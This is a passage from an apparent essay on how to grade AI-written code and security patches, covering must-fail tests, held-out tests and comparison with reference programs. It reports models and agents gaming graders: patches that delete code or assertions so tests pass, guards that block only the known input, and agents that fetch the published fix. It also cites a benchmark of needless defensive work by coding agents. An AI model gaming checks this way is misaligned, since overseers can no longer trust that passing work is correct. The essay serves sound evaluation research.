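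An older comparison, *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025), suggests the opposite. It analyzed more than 500,000 Python and Java samples and lists improper exception handling among the typical faults of the human code. Its three models, ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder, wrote functions from short descriptions. These functions were shorter and simpler than the human versions, so they may contain few exception handlers of any kind. The agents in Parris's sample were changing existing projects, where files go missing and connections drop. His comparison is therefore closer to how people now use these tools, but it is only one observational study and does not settle the question.

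Tests seldom run error-handling code. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) counted the lines that agents added but no test ran. In Python, tests missed 81.0% of the 1,356 lines in try/catch blocks, compared with 63.1% of assignments. In Java, they missed 86.0% of try/catch lines, compared with 16.1% of assignments, though the Java sample had only 43 try/catch lines. If no test triggers an error, the test results are the same whether the handler discards the error or reports it.

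### Does training cause it?

Parris calls his explanation the Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis. Developers train models partly on feedback from human raters or automatic tests, and a program that crashes tends to score worse than one that runs and returns something slightly wrong. Over many rounds, this would favor code that appears to work under the conditions the raters are likely to try. The path from V1 to V4 was similar, with the panic checker in place of the training reward.

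*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on its model of that name, acknowledges that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, can strengthen behaviour that raises scores without improving the work. In the cases it describes, agents that had to repair a bug found the published fix and used it to build their patch. This shows that a model can learn to exploit a test-based reward, but not that it learns to swallow errors.

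Other explanations fit the same observations. Models learn from human code, and people suppress errors too, as Parris's 185 failures in human files show. Users and prompts also ask for robust code, and a model may respond with a handler that catches everything. Models may also hide errors because they are too cautious in general. *ParanoiaEval* (2026), a benchmark of unnecessary defensive work by coding agents, groups needless guards and fallbacks with needless backups, repeated checks and requests for confirmation. A reward for code that runs could explain the fallbacks, but it's hard to see how it would teach a model to ask for confirmation.

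Parris's numbers only partly fit his hypothesis. It predicts that models will prefer returning some value to raising an error, yet the AI and human files were about even on fallbacks and ambiguous return values. He proposes a more informative experiment that would give the same tasks to a base model and to the version trained on human feedback. If the base model swallows errors just as often, imitation of human code is the better explanation. If the trained version does it more, the cause lies somewhere in the feedback training, but that training changes many habits at once, so a preference for running code would be only one possible cause.

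## Adding tests: which few inputs expose useless code

A grader can catch the result of code like `unwrap_or(0)` by checking an answer, whatever taught the model to write it. Each test pairs one input with the expected output or error. Two tests with different expected results are enough to catch programs that return a constant.

### Two tests against every constant

A program that returns the same value for every input can't pass two tests with different expected outputs. Testing `total` on the lists (120, 35, 7) and (50), whose totals are 162 and 50, therefore rules out every constant, so the grader doesn't have to guess which one a model will choose.

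The tests need different expected outputs. `total` should return 0 for an empty list, for (0) and for (0, 0, 0), so V3, which always returns 0, passes all three tests. The empty list is a natural first test, but for many tasks its expected output is the value that a do-nothing program returns.

Tests drawn at random may all have the same expected output, and this problem is worst for yes/no tasks. Suppose a function must report whether every line in a list is readable, and the right answer is "yes" for half of the inputs. A program that always answers "yes" passes one random test with probability 1/2, and *k* independent ones with probability 2⁻ᵏ. With five tests per task, that is 1 in 32, so always answering "yes" would solve about 31 tasks in a benchmark of 1,000. Choosing one test with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no" for each task would reduce that number to zero.

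Random tests are even weaker when most inputs have the same answer, as is often the case in real data. If a share *p* of inputs has the answer "yes", a program that always answers "yes" passes *k* random tests with probability *p*ᵏ. When 95% of lists are readable, this program passes ten random tests about 60% of the time and fifty about 8% of the time.

### One ordinary test and one must-fail test

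V4 and V5 read their input, so the argument about constants does not apply to them. They go wrong only on an unreadable line, and exposing them takes a must-fail test, which uses a bad input and passes only if the program reports an error. Here is one ordinary test for `total`, followed by one must-fail test:

```rust
assert_eq!(total(&["120", "35", "7"]), Ok(162));
assert!(total(&["120", "x5", "7"]).is_err());
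```

| Version | (120, 35, 7) must give 162 | (120, x5, 7) must give an error |
|---|---|---|
| V1: aborts on an unreadable line | passes | fails |
| V2: correct | passes | passes |
| V3: returns 0 at once | fails | fails |
| V4: counts an unreadable line as 0 | passes | fails |
| V5: stops at an unreadable line | passes | fails |
| V6: always returns an error | fails | passes |

Only V2 passes both tests. Tests of only one kind, however many, would not single it out, because V4 passes every test on readable lists and V6 passes every must-fail test.

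The ordinary test also catches programs that do the wrong task. A program that finds the largest amount in the list instead of the total returns 120 here and fails.

The must-fail test has to distinguish a reported error from an abort. A grader that runs the program from outside and checks only for a non-zero exit code (the number a program returns when it ends, where 0 means success) would count V1's panic as a reported error. The test also depends on the task defining what counts as bad input. If the task said to count unreadable lines as 0, the same list would need an ordinary test with the answer 127.

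To survive the pair, a wrong program must return exactly 162 for one list and an error for the other. Its behaviour therefore has to depend on what the lines contain. This one manages it without adding anything:

```rust
fn total(lines: &[&str]) -> Result<u64, String> {
    for line in lines {
        line.parse::<u64>()
            .map_err(|_| format!("unreadable line: {line}"))?;
    }
    Ok(162)
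}
```

A second ordinary test with a different total rejects it, for the same reason that two tests reject every program that returns a constant. V2 with `saturating_add` in place of `checked_add` is more likely to pass, because its only fault is that it doesn't report overflow as an error. Catching it requires another must-fail test, such as the largest 64-bit number followed by 1. A task with several reasons to fail needs a must-fail test for each, so `total` needs four tests: two lists with different totals, an unreadable line and an overflow.

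Even then, a program that adds only the first three lines could pass all four tests. A few tests can reject the common kinds of useless program, but some wrong program will always pass them.

### Repair tools that passed tests by deleting code

Program-repair researchers ran into this problem before LLMs wrote much code. The repair tools GenProg, RSRepair and AE accepted any small change that made a faulty program pass its tests. GenProg's developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the patches.

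For 37 of the 55 bugs, none of the reported patches gave the right output even on the inputs in the test suite. Some test scripts checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, which amounts to checking that it terminates without panicking on one input. A patch that made the program quit early with that code would pass.

Most of the patches that gave the right output on every test input were equivalent to deleting functionality in one place, such as by removing a block of code or inserting a `return`. This was true of 104 of GenProg's 110 patches, 37 of RSRepair's 44, and 22 of AE's 27. Some of the deletions removed features that users wanted, and others introduced new buffer overflows. By the researchers' count, GenProg correctly fixed 2 of the 105 bugs.

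They then built Kali, a tool that can do little except delete code. It removes a line or block, forces an `if` condition to be always true or always false, or inserts a `return`. Kali produced patches that passed the tests for 27 bugs, with correct patches for 3 of them. GenProg, which can make a much larger range of edits, produced passing patches for 18 bugs and correct ones for 2, while AE produced passing patches for 27 and correct ones for 3. If a tool that does little except delete code performs as well as tools that try to repair it, passing the tests is not good evidence of a repair. The same idea can be used to measure a test suite, by emptying functions on purpose and checking whether any test fails.

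Human developers had used these test suites without much trouble, since a developer fixing a bug rarely deletes the feature that contains it. Qi and colleagues conclude that a suite can be good enough for people but too weak for a tool that relies only on whether the tests pass.

The researchers also reran GenProg on the bugs it had patched wrongly, with corrected scripts and extra tests that exposed each wrong patch. GenProg then produced no patches at all, which is a good result for a grader because a modest number of tests removed every false pass. However, the researchers wrote those tests after seeing the wrong patches. Someone who writes the tests first has to anticipate what functionality might be deleted, and testing each feature and each error is a reasonable way to do that.

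A year later, Tan, Yoshida and colleagues, in *Anti-patterns in Search-Based Program Repair*, proposed banning suspicious edits instead of strengthening the tests. They inspected the patches from GenProg and a newer tool, SPR, and drew up seven kinds of edit that a repair tool should not make, even if the tests pass:

| Forbidden edit | Example |
|---|---|
| Delete a return, exit, error call or assertion | A function in the image library libtiff still prints "Not a PPM file" but no longer exits |
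| Delete an `if`, `switch` or loop | PHP no longer checks whether a function call failed |
| Delete the only statement in a block | A failure branch no longer sets the value that signals failure |
| Delete an assignment that a later `if` relies on | The program no longer stores the result of an error check |
| Delete the update of a loop counter | A loop loses the line that changes its variable |
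| Insert an early `return` or `goto` | PHP returns just before it would report a bad string offset |
| Insert a condition that is always true or always false | The web server lighttpd never takes a branch that skips an item |

Several of these are swallowed errors, which someone could just as easily write into new code. They were also common. Among plausible but wrong patches, 28% of GenProg's deleted an `if` statement, and 39% of SPR's inserted a condition that was always false.

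Tan and colleagues added the bans to both tools and tested them on 86 real bugs from 12 programs. The resulting patches removed less functionality and more often pointed to the right line or function. In a later trial on 14 bugs, described in *Anti patterns for Java Automated Program Repair Tools*, the bans cut the number of patches that passed the tests from 67 to 29.

The bans have the same weakness as lint rules because they depend on the form of an edit. Changing `unwrap()` to `unwrap_or(0)`, which turns V1 into V4, violates none of the seven. The bans can also block a good fix, since the correct patches for two of the bugs Tan and colleagues examined contained a forbidden edit. The researchers say the bans do not provide a better criterion of correctness. The must-fail test provides one, at least for unreadable lines.

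### What a project's existing tests miss

LLM-based repair tools can make a much wider range of edits than GenProg, but a similar gap has appeared. In *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called PVBench from 209 vulnerabilities in 20 C and C++ projects, including PHP and the standard Python interpreter. They ran three repair tools five times on every vulnerability with each of two models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, for a total of 6,270 attempts.

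The researchers first graded each patch in the usual way. The proof-of-concept input, which is known to trigger the vulnerability, had to stop crashing the program, and the project's existing tests had to pass. In total, 2,952 patches met both conditions. They then ran the tests that the project's maintainers had added with their own fix, and 1,250 of these patches (42.3%) failed.

The added tests mostly reuse the proof-of-concept input, but they also check what the program does with it. In the Python interpreter, one vulnerability caused a crash when a script called `sys.remote_exec(0, None)`. The maintainers' test requires both that call and `sys.remote_exec(0, 123)` to raise a `TypeError`. A test for HDF5, a library for storing scientific data, requires the dangerous call to return the library's failure code. A test for the XML library libxml2 compares the error message with the expected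 text. These are all must-fail tests, so a patch that stops the crash by skipping the work and returning normally would pass the proof-of-concept check but fail them.

Other added tests expect a normal result. PHP's `range(9.9, "0")` should return a descending list of numbers, because `range` accepts a mix of numbers and text. One patch stopped a crash in `range` by requiring both arguments to be text, so this call raised an error. A must-fail test would not catch that mistake, and the project's existing tests did not either.

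Maintainers typically get the expected result by running a trusted, repaired version of the program on the proof-of-concept input and recording what it does. The grader needs hardly any new inputs because it already had the crashing one and lacked only the expected result.

Yu and colleagues compared the 1,250 failures with the maintainers' fixes by hand:

| Type of failure | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
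| Right place, but the change broke specified behaviour | 680 | 54.4% |
| Changed a different function from the maintainers | 515 | 41.2% |
| Poor coding practice | 55 | 4.4% |

In Python's `ast` module, which represents programs as trees, a repair tool made a change in the wrong place. The interpreter crashed on a missing value if a script deleted the required attribute `_fields` and then created a tree node. The tool added a check for the missing value in the function where the crash occurred. The maintainers instead changed the code that creates the node, so that a missing `_fields` is an error from the start. The tool's check has the same form as the one in `first_byte`, which returned 0 for packets that the program had never read.

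The 42% figure measures disagreement with the maintainers, and some of the patches counted in it may be reasonable. A crash report does not always specify the correct behavior, and a patch might report a sensible error in different words than a test requires. Yu and colleagues note that many of the requirements appear only in documentation, which the tools did not necessarily have. But the added tests also accept some wrong patches. The researchers read the 1,702 patches that passed every test and found that 172 (10%) got around a check instead of fixing the fault. Some allocated far more memory than the program needed, and others deleted an assertion or altered a variable just before it so that the assertion would hold. Without those patches, 1,530 of the original 2,952 remain, or about 52%.

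For 28% of the vulnerabilities, the tools produced patches that passed the basic grading, but all of those patches failed the added tests. On those vulnerabilities, accepting a patch because several attempts had all stopped the crash would have been wrong every time.

The models in PVBench date from 2025. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) tests newer models and adds other languages, with 62 bugs in Go, 25 in Rust and 25 in C or C++. It is the study behind the PHP example that Help Net Security reported. Its grader rebuilds the project, then runs the proof-of-concept input, the existing tests and the maintainers' added test, in that order. A bug enters the dataset only if the maintainers' own patch passes all four steps, which guards against broken tests. The newest of three generations of Claude models stopped the crash on about 90% of the bugs but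 passed the maintainers' tests on only about 61%.

PVBench's best combination of tool and model stopped the crash without breaking existing tests in 83.5% of attempts, and also passed the added tests in 50.1%. The two studies used different bugs, so comparing them doesn't show how much models have improved. In both, a grader without the added tests would have accepted many patches that fail them.

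### When functionality tests count towards the grade

*CRSBench Results*, from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), reports results from a benchmark for cyber reasoning systems, which find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. A patch counts as a success only if it stops all the known crashing inputs for the bug, including variants, and passes the project's functionality tests. Three coding agents made 2,736 attempts in total. Codex with GPT-5.4 succeeded in 87.3% of its attempts, Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro in 86.6%, and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 in 86.3%.

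The two requirements catch different shortcuts. A guard that blocks one particular input fails on variants of that input, and deleting the vulnerable feature fails any functionality tests that use it. Success fell to 75% when the real fix changed 14 or more lines, and to 81% when the real fix was outside the file where the crash appeared. In the second case, the most tempting wrong fix is probably a guard at the crash site.

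These success rates are much higher than PVBench's, but the grading behind them doesn't require a test written for each fix. They are more comparable to the newer study's 90% than to the 61%, and some of the successful patches might fail the maintainers' added tests.

A project's functionality tests may also never run the repaired code. *PatchBench* (2026) gives this as a reason not to rely on them, and warns that a single crashing input cannot distinguish a thorough fix from a guard that happens to block that input. Its 213 tasks, from 32 C and C++ projects, therefore check each patch on both crashing inputs and benign ones, on which the program should behave as before. The benign inputs correspond to the ordinary tests for `total`, and they reject a patch that behaves like V6.

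### A study that graded patches by reading them

One widely reported figure on AI-written patches comes from a study that graded them without a fixed test suite. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 for the password-manager company 1Password. They used six serious vulnerabilities in open-source software, including the Linux kernel and Google Chrome. The projects disclosed all six between late March and mid-May 2026, so the fixes were unlikely to be in the models' training data. Each real fix involved several files, functions or code paths.

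For each vulnerability, the researchers ran the model in three modes. In one it wrote a single patch, in another it could revise the patch using feedback from a checker, and in the third it explored freely. They combined each mode with nine prompts, some of which contained wrong information about the cause or the fix. The model made 20 attempts for each combination of vulnerability, mode and prompt, producing 6,480 patches. The researchers excluded 400 of these because the model appeared to have looked up the real fix.

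On average, 26.0% of the remaining patches removed the vulnerability without causing other harm. Another 20.1% removed it but changed unrelated behaviour, for example by rejecting valid inputs along with malicious ones. The other 53.9% left the vulnerability in place, introduced a new one, or both. According to 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), the share of clean fixes was 31% when the prompt contained only correct guidance and 15% when the guidance was wrong.

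More than a third of the patches that removed the vulnerability were fragile. In Spring AI, a Java framework, user input could reach a component that evaluates expressions as code. Both models often escaped certain characters in the input. This blocked the example attack, but other inputs might still reach the component, so a proper fix would replace it with a restricted one.

The same two models graded the patches. Each patch was graded by the model that wrote it, working from a fresh start, and by the other model, and the researchers averaged the two grades. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post, points to figures later in the paper. The automatic grades matched the researchers' judgement 65.9% of the time. In the Linux kernel, 248 patches repeated an error that the maintainers had made in their first fix and then corrected, and the grading flagged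 only 24 of them. *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (Hussain, 2026) adds that the paper overlooks earlier work and contains arithmetic mistakes, and notes that the security firm Trail of Bits called the benchmark misleading.

These objections make 26.0% a rough figure, and it doesn't describe patches in general because it comes from six difficult vulnerabilities. The kernel case is the most useful part for someone designing a grader. The models judged patches against the maintainers' first fix, so a patch that repeated its error looked correct. A test on the input that triggers the error would have failed every patch that repeated it. Anthropic, which makes one of the models, similarly recommended to 1Password that verification rest on running the code instead of inspecting it.

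### Tests that the model cannot see

Models can also pass the tests they are shown without doing the task, for example by returning the expected outputs for exactly those inputs. A held-out test, which the model never sees, makes this much harder. Suppose the visible tests require `total` to return 162 for (120, 35, 7) and an error for (120, x5, 7). A model can write a program that recognises those two lists, but that program can return 58 for the held-out input (50, 8) only by luck or by adding the numbers.

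*P2Patch* (2026) applies this to vulnerability repair, using 101 known vulnerabilities in Java, C and C++ projects. Its repair system finds a working attack and requires the patch to block it. It then looks for other ways to exploit the same flaw in the patched program. The final security tests do not affect whether a patch is accepted, and the people who review patches by hand cannot see them. A patch that blocks only the attacks the system tried can therefore still fail those tests.

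Hiding the tests is not enough if the answer is available elsewhere. In the study that Help Net Security covered, an agent with web access fetched the maintainers' fix within its first four actions. Another agent searched the project's full history and reproduced an earlier, related fix almost line for line, as a human developer might reasonably do. In an early version of the setup, an agent read a configuration file that pointed to the correct patch.

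Repeated grading also reveals information about hidden tests. Suppose a yes/no task has one held-out test, and a model may resubmit after each failure. If "yes" fails, "no" must pass, so a program that always gives the same answer can pass by the second attempt. Two held-out tests with opposite answers prevent this, because no single answer passes both. A model can still learn something from each result, so a grader that allows many attempts should keep some tests for a final run and not report that run's result to the model.

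## Comparing outputs with a trusted version of the program

Someone worked out the expected result by hand for each of the four `total` tests. A grader with a correct version of the program can instead run it to get expected results for any number of inputs. Software testers call this differential testing, which means running two programs on the same inputs and comparing what they do. In grading, the two programs are the submission and the reference program, a trusted version whose outputs the grader treats as correct.

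### How the comparison works

The procedure has five steps:

1. Obtain a reference program. For `total`, this is V2.
2. Generate inputs. A fuzzer, a script or a language model can produce lists of lines, and nobody has to add them up.
3. Run both programs on every input.
4. Run the reference again, and discard any output that changes from one run to the next.
5. Compare the outputs that remain.

`total` always gives the same answer for the same list, so it doesn't need step 4, and the rest fits in a short loop:

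```rust
for lines in &inputs {
    let expected = reference::total(lines).ok();
    let actual = submitted::total(lines).ok();
    assert_eq!(actual, expected);
}
```

Here `.ok()` leaves a total unchanged and turns any error into `None`. The two programs must therefore return the same total or both return an error, but their error messages may differ. If `inputs` contains both readable and unreadable lists, the loop rejects V1, V3, V4, V5 and V6.

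A fuzzer with no information about the task won't produce that mixture. `parse` accepts three random printable characters as a number about once in 800 tries, so a list of three such lines is readable about once in 470 million. V6, which always returns an error, would match the reference's output on practically every list.

An input that both programs reject shows only that the submission rejects it. Such inputs are worth keeping because V4 and V5 fail on them, but the grader should separately count the inputs that the reference accepts and require some. *PatchBench*, which checks patches on both crashing and benign inputs, requires at least one benign input with an output to compare for every task. Where fuzzing cannot supply one, a script wraps the fuzzer's bytes in the smallest valid file that the program will read. For example, the chemistry library RDKit expects a description of a molecule,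 and without the wrapper it would return the same failure value for every input. One comparable input is a low minimum, though, since a program that returns a constant could match it by luck.

Step 4 is necessary because some programs give different outputs when run twice on the same input. They print the time or a memory address, or list items in no fixed order. *PatchBench* compiles and runs the reference three times and drops any input whose output changes. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026), which tests AI-recovered source code, counts a difference on real-world code only if it recurs in four re-runs of both programs. More runs make it less likely that a varying output goes unnoticed. If an output flips at random between two values, three runs give the same value a quarter of the time, and twenty runs do so about once in 500,000.

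In step 5, the grader can compare final outputs, meaning whatever the program returns, prints or writes to a file. It can also compare internal state, the values of variables while the program runs. Comparing internal state can reveal a fault that doesn't affect the output on the inputs tried, but two correct programs may have different internal states. For example, V2 and a version of `total` that starts from the last line both return 162 for (120, 35, 7), but after two lines V2 has a running sum of 155 and the other version has 42.

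Comparing the text of the two programs is simpler than running them, but it rejects too many correct programs. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of how researchers decide whether a patch is right, cites a study of 177 patches that people had judged correct. Of these, 45 differed in their code from the developers' own patches, and some changed a different place in the program.

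### Where the reference comes from

When the task is to repair a known bug, the trusted version is usually the program with the developers' own fix. Benchmark builders have that fix because they work from past bugs, but a team that has just discovered a bug doesn't have one yet.

That team does have the buggy version, which still handles many inputs correctly. *DeepDiff* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) uses it as the reference for security patches. A patch should change what the program does on the crashing input and preserve its behaviour on every input the old version handled without crashing.

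One case comes from OpenSC, a library for smart cards. A function turned a name into a number and used it as an array index without checking that it was small enough. A faulty patch reversed the test for whether the name was readable, so the function returned `NULL` for every name it could read. The crash stopped because the function never reached the array. The patch compiled and passed the project's tests, although it had removed the feature. The old version creates a file for any valid name and the patched one never does, so comparing them on a single valid name exposes the fault.

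Sarker and Lahiri tested the method on 118 vulnerabilities from 40 C and C++ projects. They altered the developers' patches, for instance by reversing a condition or shifting a limit by one, which gave them 251 faulty patches that still stopped the crash, alongside 134 correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 read the old and new code and proposed inputs on which the two might differ. When the researchers ran those inputs and looked only for new crashes or a failed build, roughly as a generic check would, they caught 6% of the faulty patches. When they compared the behaviour of the two versions on the same inputs, they caught 64%.

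The choice of inputs also mattered, since inputs made by mutating the crashing one exposed only 10% of the faulty patches. The experiment is weaker evidence of how often AI-written patches fail in this way, because the researchers made the faults themselves.

The comparison also flagged 18% of the correct patches. The researchers attribute 29% of these false alarms to weaknesses in the analysis, such as its crude comparison of internal state, which can mistake a renamed variable for a change in behaviour. In other cases, the developers had meant to change the behaviour. In another OpenSC bug, the old code carried on when an operation returned an error code, and the developers' fix made it return the error. Compared with the old version, that fix looks like a fault, while a patch that still ignored the error would pass. Sarker and Lahiri therefore treat a difference as a reason for a developer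 to look at the patch, along with the input that revealed the difference.

In translation, the original program defines the task, so there is no such doubt about what the developers meant. Running a Rust translation of `cat` beside the C version on a few files would show whether it still prints a file, which the count of `unsafe` lines could not. Decompilers, which recover source code from a compiled program, can be tested the same way. *Revisiting Re-executability* (2026) uses the original binary as the reference and searches systematically for inputs on which the recovered code behaves differently. The search found such inputs for 4.5% of the recovered programs that had passed every supplied test. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* gives a separate verdict to recovered code that no longer crashes where the original does, so such code does not count as a match.

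The trusted version can be a running application instead of source code. In *ProgramDistill* (2026), coding agents rebuild missing parts of a web application while using a working copy in a browser. The agents may name and organise their code however they like, and the grader replays recorded interactions to see whether the rebuilt application responds as the original did.

### Comparing internal state

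Meta released an early benchmark of this kind, AutoPatchBench, in April 2025. It contains 136 vulnerabilities that fuzzers had found in C and C++ projects, each with a crashing input and the developers' fix. The patched program must compile, no longer crash on the original input, and then run through ten minutes of further fuzzing without crashing. Finally, a script compares it with the version the developers repaired.

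The script compares the internal state of the model's patched program with that of the developers' version. The two patches may change different functions, so the script traces the chains of calls that lead to each change and finds the lowest function they share. In that function's caller, it uses a debugger to compare arguments, return values and local variables after the patched code has returned. It runs each input three times and ignores values that vary. It also ignores any field whose name contains "build" or "time", since build identifiers differ between any two compiled versions, so it would miss a wrong value in a field called `timeout`. If the analysis runs out of time on both programs, the script counts them as equivalent.

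Meta tried several models on 113 of the simpler vulnerabilities. Each model's patches stopped the crash in about 60% of cases and passed both the fuzzing and the comparison in between 5% and 11%. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figures were 61.1% and 5.3%. The basic patch generator showed the model only the functions on the crash stack (the function calls in progress when the program crashed) and let it rewrite one of those functions. Meta presents the results as a preliminary baseline, not a rigorous comparison of models.

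Security experts then read 44 patches by Llama 4 Maverick that had stopped the crash and survived the fuzzing:

| | Comparison accepts | Comparison rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts accept | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Experts reject | 7 | 32 | 39 |
| Total | 12 | 32 | 44 |

All 44 programs had passed what amounts to a generic grader, but only 5 of them (11%) were right. After the comparison, 12 programs remained, and 5 of those (42%) were right. The comparison reduced *w* in the earlier formula, the share of wrong programs that pass, from 1 to 7/39, or about 0.18.

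The comparison rejected none of the five good patches, but five is too few to conclude that it rarely rejects good ones. If it wrongly rejected 45% of good patches, it would still accept all five about one time in twenty.

Some of the patches prevented the crash by altering or removing code but left the fault in place. Meta calls this cheating, and saw it more often when the generator asked the model to try again within the same conversation. The comparison caught most of these patches.

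### Comparing final outputs

*PatchBench*, a benchmark released in September 2026 by researchers at the University of Maryland, compares final outputs because equivalent programs can pass through different intermediate states. To make the 213 tasks hard, the researchers kept only vulnerabilities whose real fix lies outside the functions on the crash stack, so adding a guard where the program crashed is rarely the right repair.

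On an older benchmark, about a quarter of the agents' patches were nearly identical to the developers' published ones. To make it hard for agents to recite a known fix, the researchers also moved each vulnerability into a newer version of its project and altered the surrounding code. On the new tasks, at most 1.4% of patches from the three agents they checked were near-copies.

For each task, they fuzz the vulnerable program for twenty minutes and sort the inputs by running them on the vulnerable program and on the reference, which contains a fix that they checked by hand. Inputs that crash only the vulnerable program test security. Inputs that crash neither are the benign ones. A patch has to meet two conditions:

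- Security: no input that crashed the vulnerable program may cause a memory error in the patched one. The program may either reject the input or handle it properly.
- Semantics: on benign inputs, the patched program must not cause a memory error, and its output must match the reference's. It must also pass every one of the project's unit tests that the reference passes.

The researchers tested 11 agents without web access. Codex, Claude Code and OpenHands are general coding agents. Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck are the top three systems from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition to find and repair vulnerabilities automatically. Each agent had a budget of 5 dollars per task, except Atlantis, which runs four groups of sub-agents at once with 5 dollars each. Atlantis could therefore spend 20 dollars per task, so its scores are not directly comparable with the others. The last column below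 is calculated from the security and combined scores.

| Agent | Stops original crash | Security | Semantics | Both | Share of security passes that fail semantics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% | 28% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% | 28% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% | 25% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% | 32% |
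| OpenHands, Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 71.8% | 62.0% | 47.9% | 33% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% | 28% |
| Buttercup | 72.3% | 58.2% | 64.8% | 42.7% | 27% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% | 40% |
| OpenHands, Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9% | 65.3% | 61.0% | 38.0% | 42% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 48.8% | 60.6% | 31.5% | 36% |
| RoboDuck | 46.5% | 39.9% | 51.6% | 29.6% | 26% |

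Whether an agent stops the original crash is a poor guide to which agent is better. Four agents stop it on 96% to 98% of tasks, but their combined scores range from 42.3% to 59.2%.

Codex's percentages correspond to 207 tasks where its patches stopped the original crash, 174 where they stopped every known crash, and 126 where they stopped every known crash and also passed the semantic checks. The other 48 of the 174 (27.6%) failed on semantics. At most four of those 48 failed because a benign input caused a memory error, since Codex had only four such failures in all. The rest gave a wrong output or broke a unit test.

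Of the 48, 18 passed the project's own unit tests and the memory checks but failed the comparison of outputs. The researchers read all 18 and found that none had properly fixed the vulnerability, so the comparison raised no false alarms in this sample. The comparison did miss some bad patches. Nine of the 126 Codex patches that met both conditions (about 7%) only partly fixed the cause of the vulnerability, and the fuzzing never reached the inputs where it remained.

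### A guard in the wrong half of mruby

One of the researchers' examples, from an older benchmark, shows how a patch can stop a crash but leave the program computing the wrong thing. It concerns mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby language. A compiler turns a Ruby program into simple instructions, and a virtual machine carries them out. Both follow a convention for calls in which up to 14 arguments go into separate slots, and 15 or more go into an array that occupies one slot.

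For a certain kind of assignment, the compiler adds two arguments of its own, so it should start packing arguments into an array when there are 13 ordinary ones. One part of the compiler allows for this, but the line that decides whether to pack still uses 14. With exactly 13 ordinary arguments, the compiler leaves all 15 unpacked. Because there are 15 arguments, the virtual machine treats whatever is in the first slot as an array. If the first argument is a number, for example, the program reads memory it should not access.

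The developers corrected the line in the compiler. The agent added a check to the virtual machine, at the point of the crash, that the first argument really is an array:

| First argument | Before any patch | Agent's patch | Developers' fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not an array | illegal read | no crash | right arguments |
| An array | wrong arguments, no crash | wrong arguments, no crash | right arguments |

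If the first argument is an array, the check succeeds, and the virtual machine unpacks that array as if it were the whole argument list. The method then computes its answer from the wrong values without any visible error. The agent had also guarded only one of several routines that read arguments, so a similar assignment to a slice of an array still caused an illegal read.

The second row shows why the choice of reference matters. Before the patch, the program already gave the wrong answer when the first argument was an array. A grader that used the vulnerable version as its reference would find no difference on that input and accept the patch. It would catch the mistake only by comparing the patch with the repaired version.

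The patched mruby still runs nearly all Ruby code correctly, so it isn't a do-nothing program. Many other patches that fail on semantics also leave the program mostly working. Claude Code stopped an overflow in the 3D-model library assimp by rewriting a loop, and the library then returned a different number of faces for a model. By contrast, Buttercup stopped an overflow in nDPI, which analyses network traffic, by deleting the whole block that extracts details of encrypted connections. Both patches fail, but only Buttercup's removes part of what the program does. The most common failure, found in 41 of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the original crash but failed later, was a guard near the crash that missed other routes to the same fault. So the 27.6% includes wrong behaviour of every kind, and only part of it is useless code in the strict sense.

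The figure also depends on the choice of tasks. *PatchBench* contains only bugs whose real fix lies outside the crash stack, which was true of just 92 of the 300 cases in the older benchmark the researchers examined. The figure would probably be lower for ordinary bugs. A larger budget helped little with the hard tasks. Raising it to $25 per task increased Codex's score from 59.2% to 61.5%, and 67 of the 213 tasks were not solved by any of the 11 agents.

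### When a difference is not an error

A difference from the reference is harder to interpret for changes to ordinary software than for memory-safety patches, because the requests are usually vaguer. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported issues in Python projects that models have to resolve. The benchmark accepts a patch if it passes the test files that the developers changed along with their own fix. Three tools had produced 877 patches that passed.

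The researchers first ran all of each project's tests, and 68 of the 877 patches failed. They then built PatchDiff, a tool that gives a language model both the patch and the developers' fix and prompts it to write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times on both versions to filter out unstable tests. It found a test that distinguished the two versions for 260 patches (29.6%), most of which had passed all of the project's own tests.

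The inputs had to target differences between a patch and the developers' fix. On a subset of 133 patches, two general-purpose test generators produced no test that distinguished a patch from the fix, while PatchDiff produced such tests for 56 of them.

One of the exposed patches concerned SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. SymPy refuses to create a point with imaginary coordinates. When users switched off automatic simplification, it refused ordinary points as well, because the unsimplified imaginary part counted as true even when it was zero. The developers corrected the check. The tool CodeStory switched it off, in effect like this:

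```python
if evaluate and has_imaginary_part(coords):   # "evaluate and" is new
    raise ValueError("imaginary coordinates")
```

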